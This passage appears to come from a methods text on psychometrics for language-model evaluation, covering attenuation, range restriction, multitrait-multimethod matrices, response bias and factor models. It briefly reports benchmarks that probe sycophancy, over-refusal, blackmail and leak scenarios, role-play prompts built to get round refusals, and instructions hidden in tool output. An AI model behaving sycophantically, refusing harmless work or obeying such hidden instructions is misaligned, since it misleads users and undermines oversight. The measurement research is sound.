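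The correction also widens the 95% interval, which already ran from −.31 to .56 for the team's correlation of .15. If both reliabilities are .30, correcting the two ends gives −1.04 and 1.85, which covers every possible correlation. The corrected value of .50 is still the best single estimate, but with an interval this wide, it doesn't favor unity over a split. These calculations also treat the reliabilities as known. If both were really .20, the corrected correlation would be .75, and if both were .50, it would be .30.

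The correction also has to use the reliability of the scores that the researchers correlated. Hedge and colleagues corrected the correlation between the stop-signal and go/no-go tasks from .52 to .90, which makes the tasks look almost identical. But the .52 comes from data averaged over both sessions, while the size of the correction matches the reliability of one session. If the scores were averages, they were more reliable than that. Adjusting the reliability with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a corrected correlation of about .72, which is still high but leaves much more room for a difference between the tasks.

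Most of the other correlations in the same study changed less after correction. The correlation between Stroop and stop-signal scores went from −.06 to −.11. After correction, stopping time correlated positively with flanker errors (.26) but negatively with flanker slowing (−.31), which isn't what one shared ability would produce. Hedge and colleagues suggest that some people consistently trade accuracy for speed. Noise can hide a correlation, but correcting for noise never changes the correlation's sign and can't turn a value near zero into strong evidence for one construct.

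Finally, the formula assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. A team can easily violate this assumption by using difference scores. Suppose it measures a model's baseline accuracy without pressure, then subtracts its accuracy with a user who objects and its accuracy with a user who flatters it. A baseline that is too low by chance makes the model look less sycophantic on both scores. Even if all three accuracies were pure noise of equal size, the two differences would correlate at .50. Correcting for low reliability would make this false correlation even larger. The team should measure a separate baseline, with different questions, for each score.

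Hierarchical models estimate the trial noise, each person's true effect and the correlation between tasks together, rather than averaging the trials first and correcting afterward. In simulations by Rouder and colleagues with two tasks, 200 people and 100 trials per condition, these models removed much of the attenuation. But when the true correlation was .20, the estimates ranged from −.29 to .58, and the typical error was about the same as with Spearman's correction. With six tasks, the hierarchical model was clearly more accurate, though its typical error was still .19.

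The main advantage of the hierarchical models is that they quantify the uncertainty in their estimates. In the simulations with two tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true correlation about 89% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow but mostly reliable. When the researchers applied the method to real Stroop and flanker data, most of the intervals were too wide for any firm conclusion, so they couldn't yet tell whether inhibition is one ability or several.

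### Too few cases

Even perfectly reliable measures give unstable correlations when there are few cases. To compute a 95% interval, statisticians transform the correlation to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), because the standard error of z is nearly the same for correlations of any size. It is about 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. An r of .30 becomes a z of .31. With 25 cases the standard error is .21, so the interval for z is .31 ± 1.96 × .21, or about −.11 to .73. Converting the ends back to r gives −.11 to .62.

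| Independent cases | 95% interval around r = .30 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −.59 to .86 |
| 25 | −.11 to .62 |
| 50 | .02 to .53 |
| 100 | .11 to .47 |
| 200 | .17 to .42 |

With 25 cases, an r of .30 is consistent both with two unrelated measures and with two fairly good measures of one construct. Attenuation adds to the problem because smaller correlations are harder to detect. In an example from Hedge and colleagues, a study with perfect measures would need 29 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .50. With reliabilities of .60, which many psychologists would call good, the expected correlation drops to .30 and the study would need 84 participants.

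### Too little variation among the cases

Height matters in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it may say little about who plays best. Statisticians call this range restriction. If someone selects cases by their scores on one test, and the relation between the tests is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation becomes:

restricted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

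Here u is the spread of scores among the selected cases divided by the spread in the full group. If r is .60 in the full group and u is .50, the correlation among the selected cases is .30 / √(1 − .36 + .09) = .35.

This could happen if the team tests only the newest flagship models and their developers have all trained them to resist pressure. Restriction also lowers reliability, because the noise stays the same while the true differences shrink. A test with a reliability of .75 in a varied group of models would have a reliability of only .43 in a group whose true scores have half the standard deviation. So the team can't use a reliability estimate from another study of a more varied group. Adding a few tiny, outdated models that do badly on everything wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would raise the correlation mostly through the gap between those models and the rest.

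Tests that are too easy or too hard restrict the range of scores by themselves. If fifteen of twenty language models never abandon a correct answer, all fifteen get the same score, and the correlation depends mostly on the other five. *Development and Validation of the IC3*, which describes an online test battery for stroke patients, shows how this affects reliability in a comparison group. Scores were widely spread on nine of the 18 tasks, where retest correlations ranged from .42 to .77. On eight others, scores bunched near the top and retest correlations ranged from −.05 to .36, although the group averages hardly changed.

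Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, sent harmful requests to 22 language models inside a role-play prompt meant to get around refusals. Eleven models refused every request, which put them at the test's ceiling. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the researchers found a correlation of .50 between scores on this test and scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks. When they averaged over three such prompts, no model remained at the ceiling and the correlation rose to .72. The ceiling may not fully explain the difference, since the added prompts also used different tricks.

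### Models from one family are not independent

All of these intervals assume independent cases. Two people who take a test are usually independent, but two language models from one developer may share training data and safety training, and sometimes both are built from the same earlier model. In the extreme case, if twenty models came from five families and the models within each family were identical, there would be only five independent cases, and the 95% interval around .15 would run from about −.84 to .91.

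Real families are less uniform, so the effective number of cases lies between five and twenty. When two tests are unrelated, this number is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b), where n is the number of models, m is the number of models per family, and a and b are the shares of each test's variance that lie between families. If both shares are .80, twenty models in five families of four count as about seven independent models.

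Wang and colleagues compared 33 models from seven developers on two safety scores, adjusted for the models' general knowledge. The developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in one score and more than half in the other. The correlation between general knowledge and safety in fictional scenarios about blackmail and leaks also varied widely between developers. It was +.71 among five models from Anthropic and −1.00 among four from Mistral.

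To check how much a result depends on particular developers' models, the team can leave out one developer at a time and recompute the correlation. It can also draw whole developers at random, with replacement, and see how much the correlation varies over many draws. Wang and colleagues used the second method on the correlation of .72, which was based on data from 19 models and eight developers, and got an interval from .17 to .97. That interval excludes zero but is consistent with anything from a weak relation to near-identity. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and the interval included zero under optimistic assumptions about those two models.

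### A trade-off that disappeared

The study by Wang and colleagues also contains a correlation that looked important and then vanished. They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent, a system that acts with software tools, could rely on one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, though not every model could complete every benchmark. Three had enough coverage for comparison:

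- R-Judge shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each was safe. For the main comparison, the researchers used the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
- AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each it completes. A higher safety score means that it completed less.

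The rank correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which compares the models' positions rather than their scores, was −.64 with the first seven models but +.02 with 18. The result from seven models looked like a trade-off, and one could easily have invented a reason for it, such as that a cautious model refuses harmful tasks but also labels harmless records as dangerous.

The researchers then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the sets, the correlation was at least .5 in either direction. With seven independent cases, two unrelated measures would give a correlation that large about as often by chance. The original −.64 had a 95% interval from roughly −.94 to .22, so it was never good evidence of a trade-off.

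The +.02 isn't good evidence of no relation either. Leaving out one developer at a time moved it anywhere from −.22 to +.39. The other two pairs of benchmarks also shifted, though only the first pair changed sign:

| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Rank correlation | Range when one developer is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +.02 | −.22 to +.39 |
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +.30 | +.03 to +.48 |
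| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −.33 | −.51 to −.23 |

Noise from the choice of questions can't explain these weak correlations. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's questions into random halves 50 times and applied the Spearman-Brown formula. The estimated reliabilities were .99 for R-Judge, .98 for InjecAgent and .96 for AgentHarm, so correcting the +.02 correlation for attenuation leaves it at +.02. These models differed so much on each benchmark that noise from individual questions hardly mattered, whereas the opposite is true of Stroop and flanker scores. But each model had only one run on each benchmark, and split halves of a single run can't measure how much the scores would change in another run.

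Some of the disagreement between the benchmarks is clear without calculating a correlation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score, because it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A developer choosing among these models therefore couldn't substitute one benchmark for the other, but this doesn't show that the benchmarks reflect unrelated properties. Wang and colleagues didn't expect the benchmarks to agree, because they test different behaviors.

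Researchers would need many more models to say more about the underlying relation. Wang and colleagues calculated that with 18 models, the smallest correlation they had an 80% chance of detecting was about .62. If the true correlation were .40, they would have detected it only about a third of the time. Hedge and colleagues calculated that a study would need 84 participants if the expected correlation were .30. Here, that would mean 84 independent models. Wang and colleagues had 22 models from only nine developers, so even those may not all be independent.

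## Separating the behavior from the way it is measured

Even very reliable tests can give different results because their formats differ. Suppose the team's test with factual questions is multiple choice, while the test with quarrels uses free-text answers scored by another language model. Some models may tend to choose the first option in any list, and others may write in a style that earns higher scores. These habits recur every time the team repeats the tests, so they raise reliability, but they aren't sycophancy. Psychologists call the resulting differences in scores method variance. Adding questions in the same format doesn't remove it, because the same habits affect the new answers.

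### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described every test as a union of a trait and a method. If two multiple-choice tests of different traits correlate strongly, the traits may be related or the format may be responsible, and the correlation alone can't show which. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each, and putting all the correlations into one table. They set four requirements for this table:

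1. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. They should correlate more strongly than tests that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than tests of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

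To build such a matrix, the team could add a second trait, harmful compliance, meaning how often a model does what a harmful request asks. It would then measure sycophancy and harmful compliance both by multiple choice and by free text. Suppose every score follows this equation, with everything standardized:

score = .6 × trait + .5 × method + error

The trait accounts for .6² = 36% of the variance in each test and the method for .5² = 25%. Suppose also that the true correlation between sycophancy and harmful compliance is .5, and that the two methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits. The expected correlations follow from what two tests share:

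- Same trait, different methods: .6 × .6 = .36.
- Different traits, same method: .6 × .6 × .5 + .5 × .5 = .43.
- Different traits, different methods: .6 × .6 × .5 = .18.
- Same trait, same method, which is the test's reliability: .36 + .25 = .61.

| | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Compliance, multiple choice | Sycophancy, free text | Compliance, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | (.61) | .43 | .36 | .18 |
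| Compliance, multiple choice | .43 | (.61) | .18 | .36 |
| Sycophancy, free text | .36 | .18 | (.61) | .43 |
| Compliance, free text | .18 | .36 | .43 | (.61) |

The two sycophancy tests measure exactly the same trait, yet they correlate at only .36. Correcting for unreliability raises this to .36 / .61 = .59. That is still far from 1 because method variance still counts as part of the true score after the correction. A team with only these two tests could easily conclude that sycophancy is two moderately related constructs.

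The two multiple-choice tests measure different traits, sycophancy and harmful compliance, but they correlate at .43. The corrected correlation is .70, which is higher than the true correlation of .50. Even if the two traits were unrelated, the shared format would produce a correlation of .25. A team that grouped its tests by their correlations would put the multiple-choice tests in one group and the free-text tests in another. This would wrongly split sycophancy by test format and merge each half with a measure of harmful compliance.

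Both mistakes are easy to find in real data. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, but the two measures of any one trait correlated at only .10 to .16. In a later study, 57 people described their attitudes in interviews, and their attitudes toward their father and their boss correlated at .64. Attitudes toward peers correlated with both just as strongly, so the .64 need not reflect a general attitude toward authority. Attitude toward the boss, as measured in the interview, also correlated at −.10 with the same attitude measured on a checklist.

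The methods in a matrix should be as different as possible, because similar methods can inflate the correlations between tests. If the effects of the two formats in the example correlated at .4, every correlation between formats would rise by .5 × .5 × .4 = .10. The two sycophancy tests would then correlate at .46, and tests sharing neither trait nor format would correlate at .28. The difference would still be .18, so the comparison remains useful even when the absolute values are too high.

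Method variance could explain the correlation of .15 in the original puzzle. If both tests have a reliability of .80 and measure sycophancy equally well, a single construct would have to account for 15% of the variance in each test and the method for 65%. But 15% is far below the half that the team committed to. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations to consider when two methods don't agree: neither method measures the trait well, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing, which is the only explanation that justifies a split.

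### Estimating trait and method effects

We can calculate the loadings and the correlation between the traits from the matrix. The trait loading is the square root of .36, which is .6. The correlation between the traits is .18 divided by .36, which is .5. Subtracting .18 from .43 leaves .25, and the square root of .25 is the method loading, .5.

This works because we assumed equal loadings and unrelated methods. A factor model, which explains correlations by a few unobserved variables, can relax both assumptions. Each test gets its own loadings on a trait and a method, and software searches for the values that best reproduce all the correlations. The team has too few tests for this. Four tests yield six correlations, while the full model has ten unknowns: eight loadings, one correlation between the traits and one between the methods. Measuring three traits with each of three methods would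 yield 36 correlations for 24 unknowns.

Even with enough tests, the estimation often fails. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that estimating the full model often produces no solution or an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even for data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable. Some assume that the methods are unrelated, some leave out one method, and others represent method effects as correlations among the errors. Each can represent only some kinds of method effects, and experts disagree about which to use.

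Researchers also have to decide what counts as a method. Campbell and Fiske show this with an old test of social intelligence whose parts covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary. If one treats social intelligence as the trait, its three parts correlate at only .23 to .31, which is lower than some of their correlations with parts of an ordinary intelligence test. But one can also use the same data to treat comprehension as the trait, and social and abstract content as two methods of measuring it. The two comprehension measures correlate at .48, which is some evidence for a trait of comprehension.

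Marsh and colleagues had data on the motivation and achievement of 18,047 students in mathematics and four sciences. Boys tended to rate their own ability higher in physics, and girls in biology. Treating the school subject as a method and removing its effects would have removed this difference, which many researchers want to study. Similarly, a team might regard repeated objections as just one method of testing sycophancy, while a developer worried about persistent users might want to measure resistance to repeated objections in its own right.

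Marsh and colleagues suggest first estimating correlations free of measurement error, then testing Campbell and Fiske's comparisons directly. This avoids estimating method factors, which is fragile, but still requires far more cases than the twenty language models in the puzzle.

### Task impurity and general capability

Tasks usually draw on abilities other than the one they are meant to measure, a problem psychologists call task impurity. How fast someone completes a Stroop task depends partly on how fast they read and name colors. A language model that abandons a correct answer when a user objects may be deferential, or it may have been unsure of the answer.

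An impure task can even give better scores to models that know less. One bias benchmark in the study by Desai and colleagues asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from a list of attributes that includes race, gender, age and education. The score depends on how much the predictions differ by race and gender, so a model that knows more about real inequality may score worse. Model rankings on this benchmark correlated more strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was .14 higher, with a 95% interval from .05 to .24.

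Partial correlation is a common remedy. It estimates how two scores would correlate among cases that all had the same value on a third variable, assuming that the relations are straight lines. For scores x and y and a third variable z, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Suppose that more capable models abandon correct answers less often, so that capability correlates at −.60 with the first sycophancy test. In the quarrels, more capable models take the user's side slightly more often, with a correlation of .30. The two tests correlate at .15, but the partial correlation controlling for capability is (.15 + .18) / √(.64 × .91) = .43. Capability had masked most of the relation by pushing the two scores in opposite directions. With twenty independent models, though, the 95% interval would run from about −.03 to .74.

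Partial correlation can also remove the construct itself. Suppose both tests measure sycophancy and nothing else that matters. Each has a loading of .7, with higher scores meaning less sycophancy, and lower sycophancy correlates at .8 with capability. The tests then correlate at .49 with each other and at .56 with capability. Controlling for capability gives a partial correlation of (.49 − .31) / (1 − .31), or about .26. The adjustment has removed almost half of the correlation, although all of it came from sycophancy.

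Suppose instead that the two tests measure only capability, again with loadings of .7, and that the benchmark the team uses to adjust for capability has a loading of .8. The three correlations are again .49, .56 and .56, and the partial correlation is again .26. The correct value is now zero, and the adjustment removes too little because the benchmark measures capability imperfectly. The same data are consistent with an adjustment that removed too much and one that removed too little, so no formula can be used to determine which occurred.

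The team has to decide whether to adjust for capability, and that depends on how it defines the construct. If sycophancy means deferring to users against one's own better judgment, factual knowledge isn't part of it, and removing the effect of knowledge makes sense. But a model can't recognize a veiled threat without understanding it, so adjusting a test of safety detection for language understanding would remove much of what the test is supposed to measure. Adjustment is also risky when capability influences the construct. For instance, if developers train their most capable models hardest against sycophancy, those models would actually be less sycophantic, and the partial correlation would remove that difference.

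The team could avoid some of this adjustment by applying pressure only on questions that a model answers correctly several times without pressure. They would then no longer mistake ignorance for deference, though each model would face a different set of questions, which may differ in difficulty.

### Applying the matrix to 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's matrix to existing benchmarks, which were not designed to cross every concept with every format. They collected 17 benchmarks of four capability concepts and 39 of seven safety concepts, and assigned each to a concept according to what its creators said it measured. They ran 53 models from 31 families on all 56 benchmarks. They compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks of the same concept with the average between benchmarks of different concepts, instead of filling in a complete matrix. They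 estimated uncertainty by resampling whole model families.

Eight of the benchmarks were unusable. Four barely separated the best models from the middle of the ranking, and on another four the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. In one of these, the instructions were to reply with a single word, even though 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route. Following the instructions made a correct answer to those questions impossible, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

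Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability benchmarks mostly agreed with others of the same label, but agreement was weak for refusal, safety detection and bias. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, so the two labels hardly distinguished the benchmarks. Many correlations across labels may come from general ability, which these comparisons didn't remove. Desai and colleagues suggest that later work subtract the main dimension of variation shared by all the benchmarks, but for safety concepts this could remove real differences in safety along with differences in capability.

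The researchers also analyzed answers to individual questions on 37 benchmarks that score each answer as right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models. One gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They hid 20% of the answers and checked how well each statistical model predicted them. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the statistical model with separate abilities predicts better, the two benchmarks probably reflect different things.

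| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | .002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | .011 |
| Both reasoning | .016 |
| Both refusal | .021 |
| Same safety concept, all seven together | .032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | .062 |

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. The gain for two refusal benchmarks is only slightly larger than for two reasoning benchmarks, so this test gives much weaker support for splitting refusal than the near-zero rank correlations do. The published intervals are very narrow, but they come from resampling questions, so they give little indication of how the results would change with other language models.

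The high value for refusal and over-refusal is also ambiguous. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. A general tendency to refuse could produce this pattern, but it would raise scores on one kind of benchmark and lower them on the other. The single-ability statistical model can't represent this inverse relation unless one set of scores is reversed first. A strong negative correlation can therefore be evidence for a common cause.

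To test for method effects, Desai and colleagues used benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of these concepts had benchmarks in several formats. The formats were multiple choice, free text that had to match a reference answer exactly, and free text scored by another language model. They tried to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was .275 for sharing a format and .138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between scoring by a language model and the other formats, the format coefficient rose to .526 and the concept coefficient fell to −.058.

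The rankings from one multiple-choice refusal benchmark, for example, resembled those from other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those from free-text refusal benchmarks. Similarly, scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

This is good evidence that format matters, but format and concept overlap in these data. If most of the benchmarks scored by a language model also measure refusal, the regression can't cleanly tell whether they are similar because of their format or their concept. Choosing a refusal from a list may also be a different behavior from writing one, since a model that can identify the safe reply may not give it when a user asks.

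Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement as evidence that the safety benchmarks are badly built, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions and may depend on the task, the user and the standards that people apply. The benchmarks' labels are also broad, so benchmarks with the same label may have had different aims. The results for refusal, safety detection and bias are therefore a reason to look for separate constructs, but they can't establish that those constructs exist.

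### Response bias in questionnaires

Many researchers measure language models with personality questionnaires written for people. A good questionnaire includes forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Agreeing with both is a sign of acquiescence. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (Dorner et al., 2023) reports that language models often agree with both.

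Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much this matters. On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, their equations for a respondent's average answers are:

forward items = trait + bias

reverse items = 6 − trait + bias

A respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items. A respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. The two averages correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in bias. With enough items to make noise negligible, bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, where r is the correlation between the two averages.

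Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 language models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Across the inventory's five traits, the correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 for people and from +.61 to +.81 for language models. Response bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the language models' correlations stayed positive when these models were excluded.

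Across language models, unflipped scores on the regular and reverse items of a single neuroticism scale correlated at +.68. Researchers normally flip the scores on reverse items so that a high score always means more of the trait, which changes the correlation to −.68. A researcher who ignored response bias would then have to conclude that neuroticism is two opposite traits.

Response bias can also make unrelated items look like measures of one trait. When bias drives the answers, forward items all correlate positively with one another. In a scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, reversing the scores on the reverse items makes their correlations with the forward items negative, so the positive and negative values nearly cancel. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales and tasks, most of them about risk-taking. The share of reverse items in a scale correlated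 with the average agreement between its items at −.95 among language models and −.41 among people. Among language models, scales with few or no reverse items reached reliabilities of .85 to .96, but agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced scales, which suggests that the high reliabilities mostly reflected a consistent habit of responding.

The effect held under ten ways of presenting the questions, and larger models showed only slightly less bias. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, their typical bias was no larger than people's, though ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

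These percentages are shares, so bias could also make up the largest part because the models hardly differ in the trait. Most models were near the midpoint of the trait scales, and items such as "I like to go to parties" may not apply to them. Some models leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones, so the bias wasn't simply a tendency to agree.

Tasks with two options have the same weakness if the option of interest is usually in the same place. Meyer and colleagues found response bias in risk tasks when models favored a label or position regardless of which gamble was there. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) presented their two-option scenarios about cultural values in a fixed order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify, the second option was the one that counted toward the score. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore seem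 to hold those values.

Balanced scales don't remove every bias. A model that describes itself as kind and calm because those answers sound good will agree with forward items and disagree with reverse items, or the other way around, just as a model that is kind and calm would. To measure this bias, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, 2026) give models the same questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once to make a good impression.

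### Self-descriptions and behavior

Personality questionnaires written for people may fail with language models because they measure the wrong traits. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. A factor analysis of the answers yielded five dimensions, and the final scales had reliabilities of at least .93.

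Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five dimensions, and three language models rated all 2,500. The study therefore measures each of the five traits by three methods: self-description, human ratings and language-model ratings.

| Dimension | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
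|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |

On average, self-descriptions correlated at .09 with human ratings, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. The reliability of the human ratings, between .31 and .62, limits these correlations to about .55 to .78, which is still well above the observed average. After correction for unreliability, the correlation for verbosity was .71, and those for the other four dimensions ranged from −.18 to .26. The intervals for single dimensions are wide. The uncorrected correlation for verbosity, .40, has an interval from −.18 to .70, and Contreras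 estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

Guardedness is the clearest case because human ratings were most reliable for this trait. People and model judges agreed about which models were guarded (.63), but the models' self-descriptions agreed with neither. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. If Contreras had compared only self-descriptions with human ratings, the low agreement could have suggested two kinds of guardedness. The model judges' agreement with people makes it more likely that the questionnaire doesn't measure guardedness as people observe it.

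Models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but only at .18 with human ratings. The correlation with the judges rose to .67 when Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so a preference for long, well-structured replies does not seem to explain it. Something else may link a language model's description of itself to the ratings that other language models give it, though 25 models are too few to establish this. Developers often use language models to score tests of other models, and agreement between two such automated measures could be a shared method effect.

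The comparison still mixes the difference between self-description and behavior with a difference in format, because the self-descriptions came from a survey and the behavior from open conversation. Format clearly mattered within the questionnaire. Contreras also wrote items that describe a scenario and ask the model to choose what it would do. These were meant to cover the same behaviors as the direct statements, but the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated on average (−.07). Questionnaires and tasks for the same trait also often correlate weakly in people, as in research on impulsivity.

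## Testing for a general factor, as in executive-function research

With two tests of sycophancy, the team can ask only whether they reflect one construct or two. With more tests, it may find that both answers are partly right, because a test can reflect something that all the tests share and something that only a few share. Psychologists who study executive functions have argued about data like this for decades.

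Weak correlations don't rule out a useful total score. Suppose six measures all correlate at .25 with one another. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their total if we use the average correlation in place of the old reliability:

6 × .25 / (1 + 5 × .25) = .67

Summing the six measures adds up what they share, while the rest partly cancels out. A researcher who looked only at the .25 intercorrelation and split the construct into six would discard this total.

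But the .67 doesn't show that the six measures have a single cause. Suppose instead that the measures form two groups of three, with correlations of .55 within each group and only .05 between groups. The average of the fifteen correlations is still .25, so the formula still gives .67, although the total now mostly reflects two nearly unrelated things. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at the pattern of the correlations as well as their average.

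### Four factor models

A factor is an inferred variable that represents what several measures share. Psychologists use four main kinds of factor model, which are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose people do nine tasks, with three meant to measure each of three different abilities.

The one-factor model is the common-cause model again. All nine tasks load on a single factor, and the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, whether or not they belong to the same group. If every loading is .5, all 36 correlations are .25.

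The correlated-factors model has one factor for each group of tasks and lets the factors correlate. In this model, the correlation between two tasks from the same group is the product of their loadings. For two tasks from different groups, we also multiply by the correlation between their factors. With loadings of .64 and factor correlations of .39, tasks correlate at .64 × .64 = .41 within groups and at .64 × .39 × .64 = .16 between groups. The model doesn't explain why the factors correlate.

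The second-order model explains the correlations among the three group factors with a general factor that influences all three. The group factors in turn influence the tasks. If each group factor loads on the general factor at .625, any two of them correlate at .625 × .625 = .39, and the tasks correlate exactly as before. With only three groups, this model usually fits exactly as well as the correlated-factors model, because its three loadings reproduce the three correlations. Testing the second-order model therefore requires at least four groups.

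In the bifactor model, the general factor influences every task directly. Each group of tasks also has a specific factor, uncorrelated with the general factor and the other specific factors. If all general loadings are .4 and all specific loadings are .5, two tasks from the same group correlate at .4 × .4 + .5 × .5 = .41. Two tasks from different groups share only the general factor, so they correlate at .4 × .4 = .16.

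| Factor model | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Product of the loadings | Product of the loadings |
| Correlated factors | Product of the loadings | Product of the loadings × correlation between the two factors |
| Second-order | Product of the loadings | As above, but a general factor produces the correlation between the factors |
| Bifactor | Product of the general loadings + product of the specific loadings | Product of the general loadings |

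Three of the four models can produce the same .41 and .16. The second-order and bifactor models can differ when loadings are unequal. In the second-order model, the general factor affects a task only through its group factor, so all tasks in a group must have the same ratio of general to specific influence. The bifactor model allows one task in a group to reflect mostly the general factor while another reflects mostly the specific one.

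### What a total score measures

Researchers who find a general factor usually want to know whether they can report a single total. Omega-hierarchical is the share of the variance in a total score that comes from the general factor:

omega-hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

We add the loadings before squaring because the general factor pushes all the scores in the same direction. In the bifactor example, the nine general loadings add up to 3.6, so the general factor contributes 3.6² = 12.96 to the variance. Each specific factor influences three tasks and contributes (3 × .5)² = 2.25. The part of each task that no factor explains has a variance of 1 − .41 = .59. These parts are unrelated, so we add their variances.

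| Source of variance in the total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 12.96 | 52% |
| Three specific factors | 6.75 | 27% |
| Noise and influences on single tasks | 5.31 | 21% |

Omega-hierarchical is therefore about .52. Total omega, which counts the general and specific factors together, is about .79. Reporting only the .79 is misleading, because a third of that variance comes from abilities that only some of the tasks share. The square root of omega-hierarchical, here .72, is the correlation between the total and the general factor. If a training program raises the total, it may have improved the general ability or only the ability behind one group of tasks.

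The Spearman-Brown formula gave .67 for both cases with six measures, but omega-hierarchical is .67 for the first and only .13 for the second. The first total is a rough measure of one thing. In the second case, the two groups of measures have little in common and the total measures it poorly, so a researcher should report the groups separately.

Adding new kinds of tasks makes a total score a better measure of the general factor than adding more tasks of the same kinds. Doubling the number of tasks in each of the three groups would raise omega-hierarchical from .52 to .58. Adding three new groups of three tasks each, with the same loadings, would raise it to .68, because the specific factors would partly cancel out.

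We can do the same calculation for a score that sums only one group's three tasks. About 41% of its variance comes from the group's specific factor, 26% from the general factor, and the rest from noise and influences unique to single tasks. So if the researcher splits the construct and gives each group its own name, less than half of the variance in each new score is specific to the group it is named after.

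Omega-hierarchical can't show what the general factor is. Nine tests could have a general factor even if they shared only a response format. In a set of sycophancy tests, the general factor could reflect the size of the language models tested.

### Nine tasks and three abilities

People with frontal lobe damage sometimes do well on IQ tests but can't control their behavior in daily life. In his 1972 review *Unity and diversity of frontal lobe functions*, the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked how far these functions reflect a single ability. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues took up the question in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000). Some patients fail the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires them to notice that the sorting rule has changed, but can solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Others show the opposite pattern. According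 to a 2018 review by Karr et al., the earliest definition of executive functions, from 1983, already had four components.

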